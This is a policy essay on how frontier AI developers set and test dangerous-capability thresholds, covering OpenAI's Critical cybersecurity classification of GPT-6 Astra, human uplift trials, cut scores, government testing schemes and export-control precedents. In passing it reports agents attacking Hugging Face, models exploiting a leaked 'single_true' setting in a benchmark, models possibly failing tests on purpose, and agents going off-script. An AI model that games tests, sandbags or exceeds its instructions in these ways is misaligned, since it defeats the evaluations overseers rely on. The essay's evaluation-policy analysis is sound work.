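The case for keeping human trials is strongest in biology, where thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-1 concern people and the work happens in a physical laboratory. Hong and colleagues point out that existing biology benchmarks mostly test factual knowledge and short tasks on a computer. Without data on people, nobody can tell whether such benchmarks predict what people do, so a developer that stops running trials because its tests seem adequate can no longer check whether they are.

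Trials with human participants make much less sense when an agent can do the whole job. OpenAI's Critical tier in cybersecurity covers a model that works without human intervention, so a trial would have no person whose improvement it could measure. Adding a person can even lower the score. In Scale AI's study, novices with AI did worse on one test than the models alone. A trial of people using agents might mainly measure whether they knew when not to intervene.

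If an agent completes an attack from a simple instruction, a person who can start the agent can probably get the same result, so its success is good evidence of danger even without a human trial. Failure is weaker evidence of safety, because a skilled person might get the agent past the step where it stopped. Developers can therefore drop human trials when an agent succeeds on a realistic version of the task, but not simply because it fails.

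Hacking tests may still need people to act as defenders. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, but warn that these are much more expensive and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Evaluators may do better to spend money on recruiting defenders than on additional novice attackers.

For everything between these two cases, the most promising use of human trials is to calibrate automated tests. Research on ordinary work already offers one design for this. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 models or a control group. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised the translators' speed by 12.3% and their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators.

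*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) describes a second experiment, also with 13 models, that covered more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by 8%. The gains were considerably larger for analytical tasks than for work in which the model had to use tools. The same improvement in a model can therefore help people more with some tasks than with others, so a developer would have to calibrate its tests separately for, say, planning an attack and carrying one out.

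Testing many models in one trial gives a much more precise estimate of the correlation between test scores and uplift. A developer that ran one trial a year, each with one new model, would have five data points after five years. An observed correlation of 0.8 would then have a 95% interval from about −0.28 to 0.99, which is too wide to tell us much. With 13 models in a single trial, the interval would narrow to about 0.45 to 0.94. This calculation ignores the error in each model's own result, and dividing 500 people among 13 models leaves only about 38 for each. The design works for continuous measurements such as time and grades, but it would fail for an outcome that only 5% of people achieve, so a misuse trial would have to score intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did.

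### A possible schedule

Active Site and RAND each took about eight months from the first session to publication. On AISI's trend, the time horizon of the best models doubles every 4.7 months, so it more than triples in that time. A testing schedule therefore has to include measures that developers can use between trials.

| When | What | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Every new model and major checkpoint | Automated tests that include anchor tasks | Under $20 for one pass through RAND's challenges, so under $600 for 30 |
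| Every five months | A panel that compares the newest model with the previous one | 25 people for two eight-hour sessions, or 400 hours |
| Every year | A calibration trial with several old and new models | Several hundred people, scored on partial progress |
| Every two years, or after a large jump on the yearly trial | A full laboratory trial in biology | About 24,000 participant-hours at the size of Active Site's |

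The five-month interval is close to AISI's doubling time, so the best models' horizons would roughly double between panels. The other intervals balance cost against the speed of progress. If AISI's doubling time fell to two months, the yearly trial would come too late to calibrate much. The dollar figure covers only model use. A proper test would also require paying people to build the tasks, reset the targets between runs and read the transcripts.

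Some trials should take place outside the schedule. In Schultzberg's main example, the surrogate is fairly good, with an *R*² of 0.6, and the developer accepts a 10% risk of error, but the test alone is enough to decide only 20% of cases. The other 80% need an experiment. A developer of frontier models can't run a human trial for 80% of its releases, but it could hold the next panel early when the automated result leaves the tier uncertain.

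A few models should also be chosen at random for human testing, including some that the automated tests place clearly below a threshold. If developers run trials only when the tests give a worrying result, they will never see the cases in which a model scores low but has a large effect on people. Schultzberg shows that a test can stop predicting the outcome in exactly those cases while all the remaining data looks normal. It would be better for an outside body to draw the models, because the developer has a reason to prefer the ones it expects to pass.

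## Placing the line and deciding when the evidence is uncertain

A developer that ran every test on schedule would still have to decide which scores are too high and what to do with a model when the tests disagree.

### Where cut scores come from

Examination boards often set a pass mark by asking experts to imagine a candidate who only just deserves to pass. In the best-known version, the Angoff method, each expert estimates the chance that this candidate would get each question right, and the average estimate becomes the pass mark. For a hacking test, the experts would imagine a model that only just meets the threshold. If they gave it a 90% chance of solving the first of four tasks, and 70%, 50% and 30% chances on the others, the pass mark would be 60%.

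Experts have no experience of a borderline model for a tier that no model has entered, whereas teachers have met many borderline pupils. Experts who interpret the threshold differently will imagine different borderline models. If the estimates of 14 experts have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of their average is about 4 points, but that doesn't include any mistake they all share.

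OpenAI set preliminary cut scores for its three new Critical-tier biology tests by surveying 14 outside experts and holding several rounds of internal discussion. For the High tier, it mostly compares models with people. On three of the four tests, the cut score is roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored. On the fourth, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

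| Test for High in biology | Cut score | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct | GPT-6 Sol, as reported | GPT-6 Luna, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 63.1% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 45.4% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 80% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 63.5% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

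The cut score of 36.4% is imprecise because it comes from only 12 people and is roughly the score of the third best. If those 12 were a random sample, the third best could plausibly rank anywhere from about the 52nd to the 95th percentile of the profession. It is also unclear why a model should become dangerous when it scores as well as a good expert. The High tier concerns help for novices, and a model could find more errors in a protocol than most scientists and still be unable to help a novice complete the work.

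OpenAI doesn't appear to require a fixed number of passes. It treats Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High, although Astra exceeded three of the four cut scores and the other two, which are cheaper models, exceeded two each. GPT-6 Sol missed a third cut score by less than the value of one question, so it would have been odd to classify it differently from Astra because of that miss.

OpenAI based its cybersecurity verdicts on the evidence as a whole. In Sandbox Bench, one of its newer tests, models try to break 22 pieces of software resembling those in OpenAI's own systems. Astra succeeded on ten, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on one each. Any cut score from two to ten would have separated Astra from the other two, so nobody had to choose one carefully, but the choice will matter when a model succeeds on five.

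A developer can add a safety margin by lowering the cut score. Suppose experts expect a borderline model to score 60%, and the test has a standard error of 5 points. Setting the cut score 8 points lower, at 52%, leaves a borderline model with about a 5% chance of falling below it through measurement error. If better tools could plausibly add another 12 points to the model's score, the cut score should be 40%. Lowering the cut score also means that more harmless models will exceed it.

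Rule-out tests need this kind of margin most, because a model that fails one may not be tested further. OpenAI didn't test GPT-6 Luna for Critical abilities in biology because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High tier. Skipping those tests saves effort and is probably safe for a model as weak as Luna. But it assumes that a model that is worse at the easier tests is also worse at the harder ones, which may not be true of a model with specialised training.

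The company that chooses the cut scores also runs most of the tests and makes the decision. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership work from an internal report on the safeguards, but outsiders see only a summary. Publishing some of the omitted details could help attackers, but an outside reviewer with access to the report could at least check that the company chose its cut scores before it saw the results.

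### How often a "below" verdict is wrong

An invented example shows how the quality of a test should affect the decision. Of 1,000 models, 200 are above the line. One test flags 80% of these and a weaker test flags 50%. Both also wrongly flag 10% of the other 800.

| | Test that catches 80% | Test that catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Above the line and flagged | 160 | 100 |
| Above the line and missed | 40 | 100 |
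| Below the line and flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Below the line and cleared | 720 | 720 |
| Share of "below" verdicts that are wrong | 40 of 760, or 5% | 100 of 820, or 12% |

Suppose that missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one. If *p* is the chance that a cleared model is above the line, releasing it has an expected loss of 9*p* and restricting it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Releasing the model is better when *p* is below 10%. A developer should therefore release a model that the first test has cleared and restrict one that the second test has cleared, even though both models received the same verdict.

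With the weaker test, the developer would restrict the model whatever the result. Acting on that test's results for all 1,000 models would lead to a total loss of 980 units (100 misses at nine units each, plus 80 needless restrictions at one each), compared with 800 for restricting every model. Acting on the better test's results would reduce the loss to 440, which gives some idea of the value of good elicitation.

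The calculation also depends on what share of models were above the line before testing. If more than a third were, even the better test would leave cleared models with a risk above 10%. A developer that keeps the same test and the same rule while its models improve will therefore eventually release models that the rule should have stopped. Nobody can look up the true share for frontier models, and the cost ratio is a value judgement, so a real case can't be decided by this calculation alone. However, a developer that uses it has to state what it is assuming.

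### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model belonged in the Critical tier for cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and internal tests run over the previous few days. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new standard.

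These measures delayed OpenAI's work and used extra computing power. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August. Monitoring a model's activity added roughly 20% to the computing power the activity itself used. OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if the monitoring system raised its most serious alert and they could not establish within 30 minutes that it was false. Some of the pauses in training were a response to an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, in which Astra had no part, so Astra's provisional classification did not cause all of the disruption.

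On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It cited the model's benchmark results, the two zero-days Astra had found during one of those benchmarks, and the expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

OpenAI released Astra for broad use on 3 September but restricted its cyber functions. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced ones, and OpenAI planned to extend access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The system card, which contained most of the evidence, came out the same day as the release. Outsiders had learned of the final classification two days earlier, but they had almost no time before the release to examine the reasons for either decision.

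The announcement and the system card also differ on one of the main findings. According to the announcement, Astra combined several flaws to take full control of the operating system. According to the system card, it found several flaws but used only one in the finished exploit. Either would be a serious result, but combining flaws usually takes more skill, so the difference would matter to anyone judging how far above the threshold Astra was.

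### Whether OpenAI and Irregular disagree

But OpenAI's system card also reports that Irregular observed no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The Critical threshold requires success against hardened targets, so this seems to be evidence that the model falls below it.

| | OpenAI's expert-led assessments | Irregular's FrontierCyber |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Widely used software, including a browser and an operating system | 226 challenges on current software and hardware |
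| Conditions | Source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents | Isolated systems without public internet access |
| Browser result | Commands run on the host machine, first on a weaker build and then on the official release | Code run inside the browser, with its content sandbox off |
| Hardest targets | Success on both named targets | No success on seven Elite challenges |

These results can all be true. Irregular switched off one of the browser's main defences, so it would not have counted a success there as an attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's test left the official release's protections on, at least in the second attempt. Astra also had advantages in OpenAI's tests that could matter a great deal on a difficult target. A model with the source code can search it directly for flaws, whereas in one of Irregular's mobile challenges Astra had to work out how the software functioned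 from the finished product.

Seven failures are also weak evidence, since a model that could break 35% of such targets would still fail all seven about one time in twenty.

The difference seems to come partly from the word "hardened". Irregular writes "fully hardened", which suggests a stricter reading, while OpenAI's threshold doesn't include "fully". When explaining the tier to the public, OpenAI has replaced "hardened" with the looser "well-protected". The two companies would disagree in substance only if Irregular's Elite challenges included software with about the same protections as OpenAI's browser. Neither names its targets, for fear of helping attackers, but they could compare lists privately and publish the result.

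Irregular's finding therefore doesn't refute the classification. The weaker point in OpenAI's case is still the word "many", since the tests were at least close to autonomous. OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but they were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. They did in effect intervene once, when they noticed that the first browser build lacked some protections and asked Astra to adapt its attack.

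Later evidence has made the classification look better justified. After Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range, the institute described the range as a "simulated, hardened enterprise network", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. This third use of "hardened" describes a whole network instead of a product, and the simulation had no defenders, so it was only a partial test. But the result is relevant to the other Critical condition, which concerns complete attacks and on which OpenAI's own published tests had provided little evidence.

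### Restricting a model before the evidence is complete

OpenAI had not yet claimed that Astra was Critical when it imposed its restrictions on 7 August. This is precautionary classification, in which a developer applies a tier's safeguards because it can't show that the model is below the threshold. The arithmetic above supports this approach. If failing to restrict a model above the line is nine times as bad as restricting one below it, a 10% chance that the model is above the line is enough to justify restrictions. A developer could still reasonably want much stronger evidence before stating that the model is above it.

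Timing is another reason to add controls before the evidence is certain. Had OpenAI waited for certainty, its staff would have used Astra without the extra controls for 25 days, when they knew least about it. If controls prove needless, a company can lift them in an afternoon, but it can't retrieve weights stolen while it waited.

Precaution is also sensible when abilities improve faster than testers can study them. On one set of capture-the-flag tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI had started planning and testing as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cybersecurity capability.

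Much of the harm from restricting Astra falls on defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real and worth fixing first, 2.4% of the time under its standard safeguards and 92% of the time with Daybreak Blue. For authorised simulated attacks, the rates were 7.4% and 76.9%. A hospital's security team without access to Daybreak Blue would get almost no help from Astra with either task, while the NCSC is urging organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI accepted that the limits would prevent some legitimate defensive work. The safeguards can also interrupt long tasks that have nothing to do with security.

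These losses belong in the cost of a needless restriction. In the invented example, if they were large enough to reduce the cost ratio from nine to seven, the limit for release would rise from 10% to 12.5%, and the model cleared by the weaker test would just qualify. OpenAI had a third option besides withholding Astra or releasing all of it, which was to restrict only certain functions and open them to vetted users. Restricting a model this way lowers the cost of a false alarm, which makes precaution easier to justify.

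A less obvious drawback of classifying models upwards when in doubt is that the tier becomes less informative. "High" in biology now covers Astra, the cheaper GPT-6 models and any model whose tests left some doubt, so readers learn little from the label about what a model can do. A company that can always classify upwards also has less reason to pay for a better test. I would keep the safeguards and change the label. Developers could report whether a model is confirmed above the threshold, confirmed below it or undetermined, and treat undetermined models as if they were above it. OpenAI did this with Astra for 25 days, which was more informative than just labelling it "Critical" would have been.

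Developers also need a way to resolve an undetermined label. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory trials with people could change its conclusion that Astra should be treated as High in biology. But such trials take so long that the label may well outlast the model's useful life.

### Testing again after release

A released model can become more capable without any change to its weights, because people build better tools around it. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run Astra continuously, have their own computer and browser, and often delegate work to further agents. OpenAI repeated some of its behaviour tests of Astra for the new product, including runs with a simulated deadline of up to a year. The move to continuous running is also a good reason to repeat the capability tests, since models score higher on hacking tasks when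 they have longer to work.

A developer could commit in advance to retesting a model when:

1. It releases a new scaffold, a larger working budget or a further-trained version.
2. An outside evaluator gets a markedly better result on a test that counted towards the tier.
3. Someone finds a fault in such a test.
4. Investigators find the model in a real attack that its tier suggests it could not have carried out.

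The third trigger has occurred in practice. In OpenAI's retired protein-binding test, some early versions of its models worked out from a setting whose name included "single_true" that exactly one protein would bind. If a fault like this had affected a result close to a cut score, the verdict would have had little support.

Some improvements won't trigger a retest, so a "below" verdict should also have an expiry date. Suppose a model can complete hacking tasks that take two hours, the threshold is eight hours, and better tools double the length of task the model can complete every nine months. The model would reach the threshold in 18 months, and a cautious developer would let the verdict lapse after nine. A verdict can last longer when the model is further below the threshold.

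Reclassification works because the developer still controls the model. OpenAI can tighten Astra's safeguards for everyone or for particular accounts it considers risky. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either. People can keep their copies and train the refusals out of them, so the judgment made at release has to remain correct whatever tools people later build.

A miss is worse when the model's weights are open, because the developer can't recall them after release. If a miss were 19 times as bad as a needless restriction, instead of nine times, the limit for release would fall from 10% to 5%, and even the model cleared by the better test, with a risk of 5.3%, would narrowly fail. Developers of open-weight models should therefore test versions that they have fine-tuned for the dangerous task, and leave a wider margin below the cut score. Retesting after release can still help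 developers warn defenders and decide whether to release the next model.

### Official testing schemes

The US federal government has set its own threshold and kept it secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA administers the tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

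Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the government finished the framework on time, in early August. Under the order, developers may choose to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order disclaims any power to license models or to require approval before release. A developer could therefore release a model that exceeds the government's threshold.

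Herald Business' *White House finalizes AI security testing framework* reported that the cut scores are classified and that officials declined to explain how they would report results. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished. Outsiders can't tell whether "covered" is closer to OpenAI's High or Critical threshold, how often the tests are wrong, or whether a developer must have a model retested when it gives the model new tools.

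In Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a columnist concedes that nobody would accept secret safety tests for medicines or cars, but argues that the science is too young to certify any AI model as safe. He says the scheme's real use is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private. Secrecy also prevents developers from training on the test tasks, but that only justifies hiding the tasks themselves. The wording of the threshold, the number of tasks and the error rate could still be published, just as examination boards publish their syllabuses and pass marks but keep next year's questions secret.

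The scheme may also miss some of the models that most need testing before release. Semafor cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones. That would exclude foreign open-weight models.

The government's civilian testing centre, formerly CAISI and now CAISSI, is poorly placed to fill the gaps. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead to findings being altered or toned down, while others think it might bring the centre more money and influence.

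In October, the centre, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. One of them, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, comes close to a retesting rule. It says developers should assess the risks before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and should start or resume only when their leadership is satisfied. The practices also call for independent outside auditors. However, they don't concern capability tiers, and they leave the standard of evidence to the company by asking only that its leadership be "satisfied".

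California's law requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, whereas the federal schemes are voluntary. Outsiders can then compare a company's conduct with its stated method. An auditor with access to internal records could confirm that the company ran every test it had promised and followed its own rules for deciding. To check whether the cut score was in the right place, the auditor would also need the results for each task, the experts' reasons for their estimates, and permission to rerun the test.

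## What export control shows about gating by technical thresholds

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly examined over several decades how officials chose the limits above which a company needs a licence to sell a computer abroad. Such export limits apply to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Governments publish the limits, and manufacturers have had years to respond, so the record gives some idea of what could happen to an AI threshold once it has been in force for a while.

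### How a company classifies a product

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Commerce Control List, which identifies goods, software and technology that may need a licence. Each entry has a code and a description, often with technical parameters such as speed or precision. A company usually classifies its own product, in roughly these steps:

1. It looks for an entry that matches the product's specifications.
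2. It checks why the government controls that entry and whether the reason applies to the destination.
3. If so, it looks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission for certain products, buyers or uses.
4. If no exception fits, it applies for a licence. Officials start from a presumption of denial for some products and countries, and decide case by case for others.

A company unsure how to classify its product can ask BIS for an official ruling. Commerce also investigates civil and criminal violations, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). AI developers also classify their own models, but no agency rules on whether a model belongs in, say, OpenAI's Critical tier.

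A small difference in a chip's specifications can determine how strictly its export is controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) put advanced chips in a new entry, 3A090, and most applications to sell them to China faced a presumption of denial. Less powerful chips went into another entry, 3A991.p, with much lighter controls. Self-classification works best when two engineers with the same data sheet would choose the same entry, which is a good reason to use numerical thresholds.

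### Computers: a limit that followed the market

Until 2006, the US set its export limit for computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. An engineer could calculate a computer's MTOPS from its design, without switching it on.

In 1996, the government relaxed the limits, relying on a Stanford University study. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for its conclusion that exports of high-performance computers could no longer be controlled, and that it hadn't assessed how countries of concern could use the computers for military purposes. GAO also pointed out that MTOPS measure a computer's theoretical performance, which can differ from its performance on a given application.

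The government raised the limits again in July 1999. The new limits were exact, but GAO could not assess the reasons for them. Officials had justified them by describing the computers as "widely available" and "uncontrollable", and neither term had a clear definition in law or regulation.

By August 2000, the limit for countries such as Russia and China was 28,000 MTOPS, according to GAO. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that in January 2002 the president announced an increase from 85,000 to 190,000. The limit had risen almost sevenfold in 17 months, while a processor whose speed doubled every 18 months would not quite have doubled in that time. The government expected servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors to be widely available, but only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had such a system. IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions* quotes the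 auditors calling the decision "analytically weak".

In 2006 the government replaced the metric with weighted teraflops, which count only high-precision calculations and give an ordinary processor a third of the weight of a vector processor, a type built for scientific work. Congress had required the president to assess the military uses of computers below any new limit and the effect on national security. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that he had again not fully met this requirement.

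GAO's main complaint throughout was about where officials had set the limit, a problem that a better unit of measurement couldn't fix. Each increase followed what manufacturers were selling or were expected to sell. The limit therefore rose over time, as a relative baseline for an AI tier can, even though a computer that could simulate a nuclear explosion in 1999 could still do so in 2002.

### Encryption: an exact number that no longer sorts products

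The main parameter for encryption is the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. The control list covers products that use symmetric encryption, in which the sender and receiver share one key, if the key is longer than 56 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tries a trillion keys per second needs about 20 hours to try every 56-bit key. Trying every 128-bit key, a common length today, would take it 2⁷² times as long.

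Key length is an exact number and a fair measure of how well encryption resists someone who tries every key. But it doesn't depend on who uses the product or why, so the same algorithm and key length can protect a hospital's records or a smuggler's messages.

Nearly all modern encryption exceeds 56 bits, so key length, much like a saturated test, now hardly separates ordinary products from sensitive ones. BIS separates them mostly through exceptions and special provisions, which depend on factors such as whether the public can buy the product and whether the customer is a foreign government. For many products, the exporter's main remaining duty is to send the government a yearly list of those it has classified.

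### AI chips: designing to the limit

BIS's October 2022 rule set two conditions for its new control on the most advanced chips, and a chip had to meet both. The first was computing performance, with a limit equivalent to 4,800 in the measure BIS now uses, total processing performance. This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The second was the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, which had to be 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

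A manufacturer therefore had to bring a chip below only one of the limits. Nvidia kept the A100 chip's computing performance, reduced its transfer rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the result in China as the A800. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that this was legal. BIS believed such chips could still "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

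In October 2023, BIS dropped the transfer rate and introduced performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS made this change to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a large one.

If a manufacturer cuts a chip with a performance of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres into three equal parts, each part has a performance of 1,600, but its density is still 6. A limit of 4,800 on performance alone would not cover the parts. The new rule does, because it also covers chips with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Cutting the chip into four would reduce each part's performance to 1,200, which is below both performance limits.

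Export Compliance Daily reports that a second, lower band starts at a performance of 2,400 or a density of 3.2, with further conditions for each. Although the new metric had closed one gap, Nvidia again designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit just below the limits, with a performance of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9.

The table shows how the criteria have changed since 2022. It leaves out the second band.

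| Date of rule | Criterion | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Performance of 4,800 and transfer rate of 600 GB/s | Licence needed for China |
| October 2023 | Performance of 4,800, or performance of 1,600 with density of 5.92 | Licence needed for more countries |
| January 2026 | Performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Case-by-case review for China and Macau |
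| November 2026 | More than 12,000,000 in total at one data centre or several linked ones | Licence needed to supply chips to centres that give companies from China and certain other countries this much computing power |

The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, such as Nvidia's H200, so a manufacturer can't design a new chip to fall just within its limits. BIS also kept the chips' classification and relaxed only the policy for reviewing licences, much as a developer can keep a model's tier fixed and adjust its safeguards.

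Exporters must also have an independent American laboratory confirm the specifications of the chips in every shipment. The laboratory may test a sample that it selects itself, and it must have no financial interest in any party to the sale. This is a stricter check on self-classification than most AI developers face.

A rule with precise limits can still be hard to follow. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to 43 comments on the earlier rule. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations. Another commenter wanted more time to prepare, and BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile the equipment it was trying to restrict.

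### "Intrusion software": a description that caught the defenders

In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinate their export controls, agreed to control hacking tools based on what the tools do. They defined "intrusion software" roughly as software designed to evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and then to take data or make a program follow outside instructions. The controls applied mainly to the systems and knowledge used to create, deliver and operate such software.

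The definition contained no number that a manufacturer could stay below. But to prove that a flaw is real, researchers often write a program that does exactly what the definition describes.

In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2015) proposed to put the Wassenaar wording into American law. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, security companies such as Symantec and FireEye objected that the definition covered their own protective products, some of which modify the code of the systems they defend. The control on technology would also have covered researchers' proofs of concept. In a public comment, the security researcher Bratus (2015) called the language "overbroad, vague" and said that BIS's published answers to common questions had fixed neither problem.

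More than a hundred members of Congress also asked the White House to intervene, as Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* reports. BIS had abandoned the proposal by September, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pardon the Intrusion* (2015). The United States later sought to renegotiate the wording of the controls.

The Wassenaar members narrowed the control on intrusion software in December 2017. They changed broad terms such as "communication with" intrusion software to "command and control", and exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a new rule in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement. The rule has a licence exception that permits most legitimate security work but excludes many government customers in countries of concern.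 Exporters also can't use the exception if they have reason to know that someone will use the product to break into a system without the owner's permission.

The functional description identified a dangerous ability fairly well, but attackers and defenders need the same ability. BIS eventually separated them by recipient and purpose, much as OpenAI does when it gives vetted defenders wider access to GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that a capability tier should describe what a model can do, without trying to define malicious hacking, and that access rules should separate attackers from defenders.

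### A limit on model weights

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied a compute threshold to AI models themselves. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, unless the developer had published the weights. BIS also told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if they were helping certain foreign companies train a model above that threshold.

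Most of the rule had a compliance date of 15 May 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. GAO's 2026 decision noted that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent the White House what appears to have been a draft of the replacement for review in February 2026, then withdrew it in March. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS removed the control on weights on 19 November. The limit had been in the regulations for 22 months without being enforced, so there is no record of how well it would have worked.

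Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has some advantages for classifying models. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when no capability test is possible. It doesn't depend on how well testers draw out the model's abilities, and a model can't lower it by failing tests on purpose.

But training compute can quickly become a poor measure of danger. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, then after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using 2.5 × 10²⁵, well below the limit. Training compute also doesn't distinguish a model that excels at hacking from one that excels at translation. And a customer can improve a model's results without more training by giving it a larger token budget.

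Training compute is also less exact than key length, because someone has to decide what to count. A developer might use one model to write training data for another, or discard several failed training runs. Counting that work could put the model over the limit. A developer could also stop training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and spend the money it saved on more computing power for each answer.

BIS's November rule restricts computing power and contains no replacement for the control on weights. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau and certain other countries "significant" computing power. BIS defines this as a total processing performance of more than 12 million, about that of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

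With 16-bit numbers, that is about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If the chips achieved 40% of this in practice, they would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations in the old limit on weights. With 8-bit numbers, they might need about five. The new limit therefore applies to customers long before they could train such a model at one site. It may also cover many who want only to run or adapt existing models. BIS uses another functional description to exempt systems that only recommend products or content.

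Now that "significant" is defined as a number, the arguments are about other words. BIS counts "linked" data centres together so that a customer can't avoid the threshold by dividing its work among sites, but companies now have to decide which of their sites are linked. The word "for" has caused more trouble. Since 2023, BIS has restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says Chinese companies appeared free to rent time on such chips in other countries. BIS now maintains that the phrase has always covered some such arrangements, including those in which a Chinese company is the main remote user of a data centre.

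WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to the regulations. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS has nevertheless advised companies that violated the restriction to report themselves.

### Choosing between numbers and descriptions

A threshold that anyone can measure gives high decision consistency, because two companies with the same product will nearly always classify it the same way. Its validity tends to decline as technology changes and manufacturers adapt to it. A description such as "intrusion software" stays more closely tied to the danger, and a manufacturer can't avoid it by changing one specification. But people disagree about what it covers, and cautious companies may give up harmless work to be safe.

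Designing to the limit isn't always bad. Suppose a developer removes material about writing exploits from a model's training data to keep the model below a cut score for hacking. If the test is valid, the developer has made a less dangerous model, which is what the tier was supposed to encourage. The A800 was a problem because the transfer rate turned out to matter much less than computing performance. A developer would be doing something similar if it raised its model's score on refusals but left the underlying ability intact.

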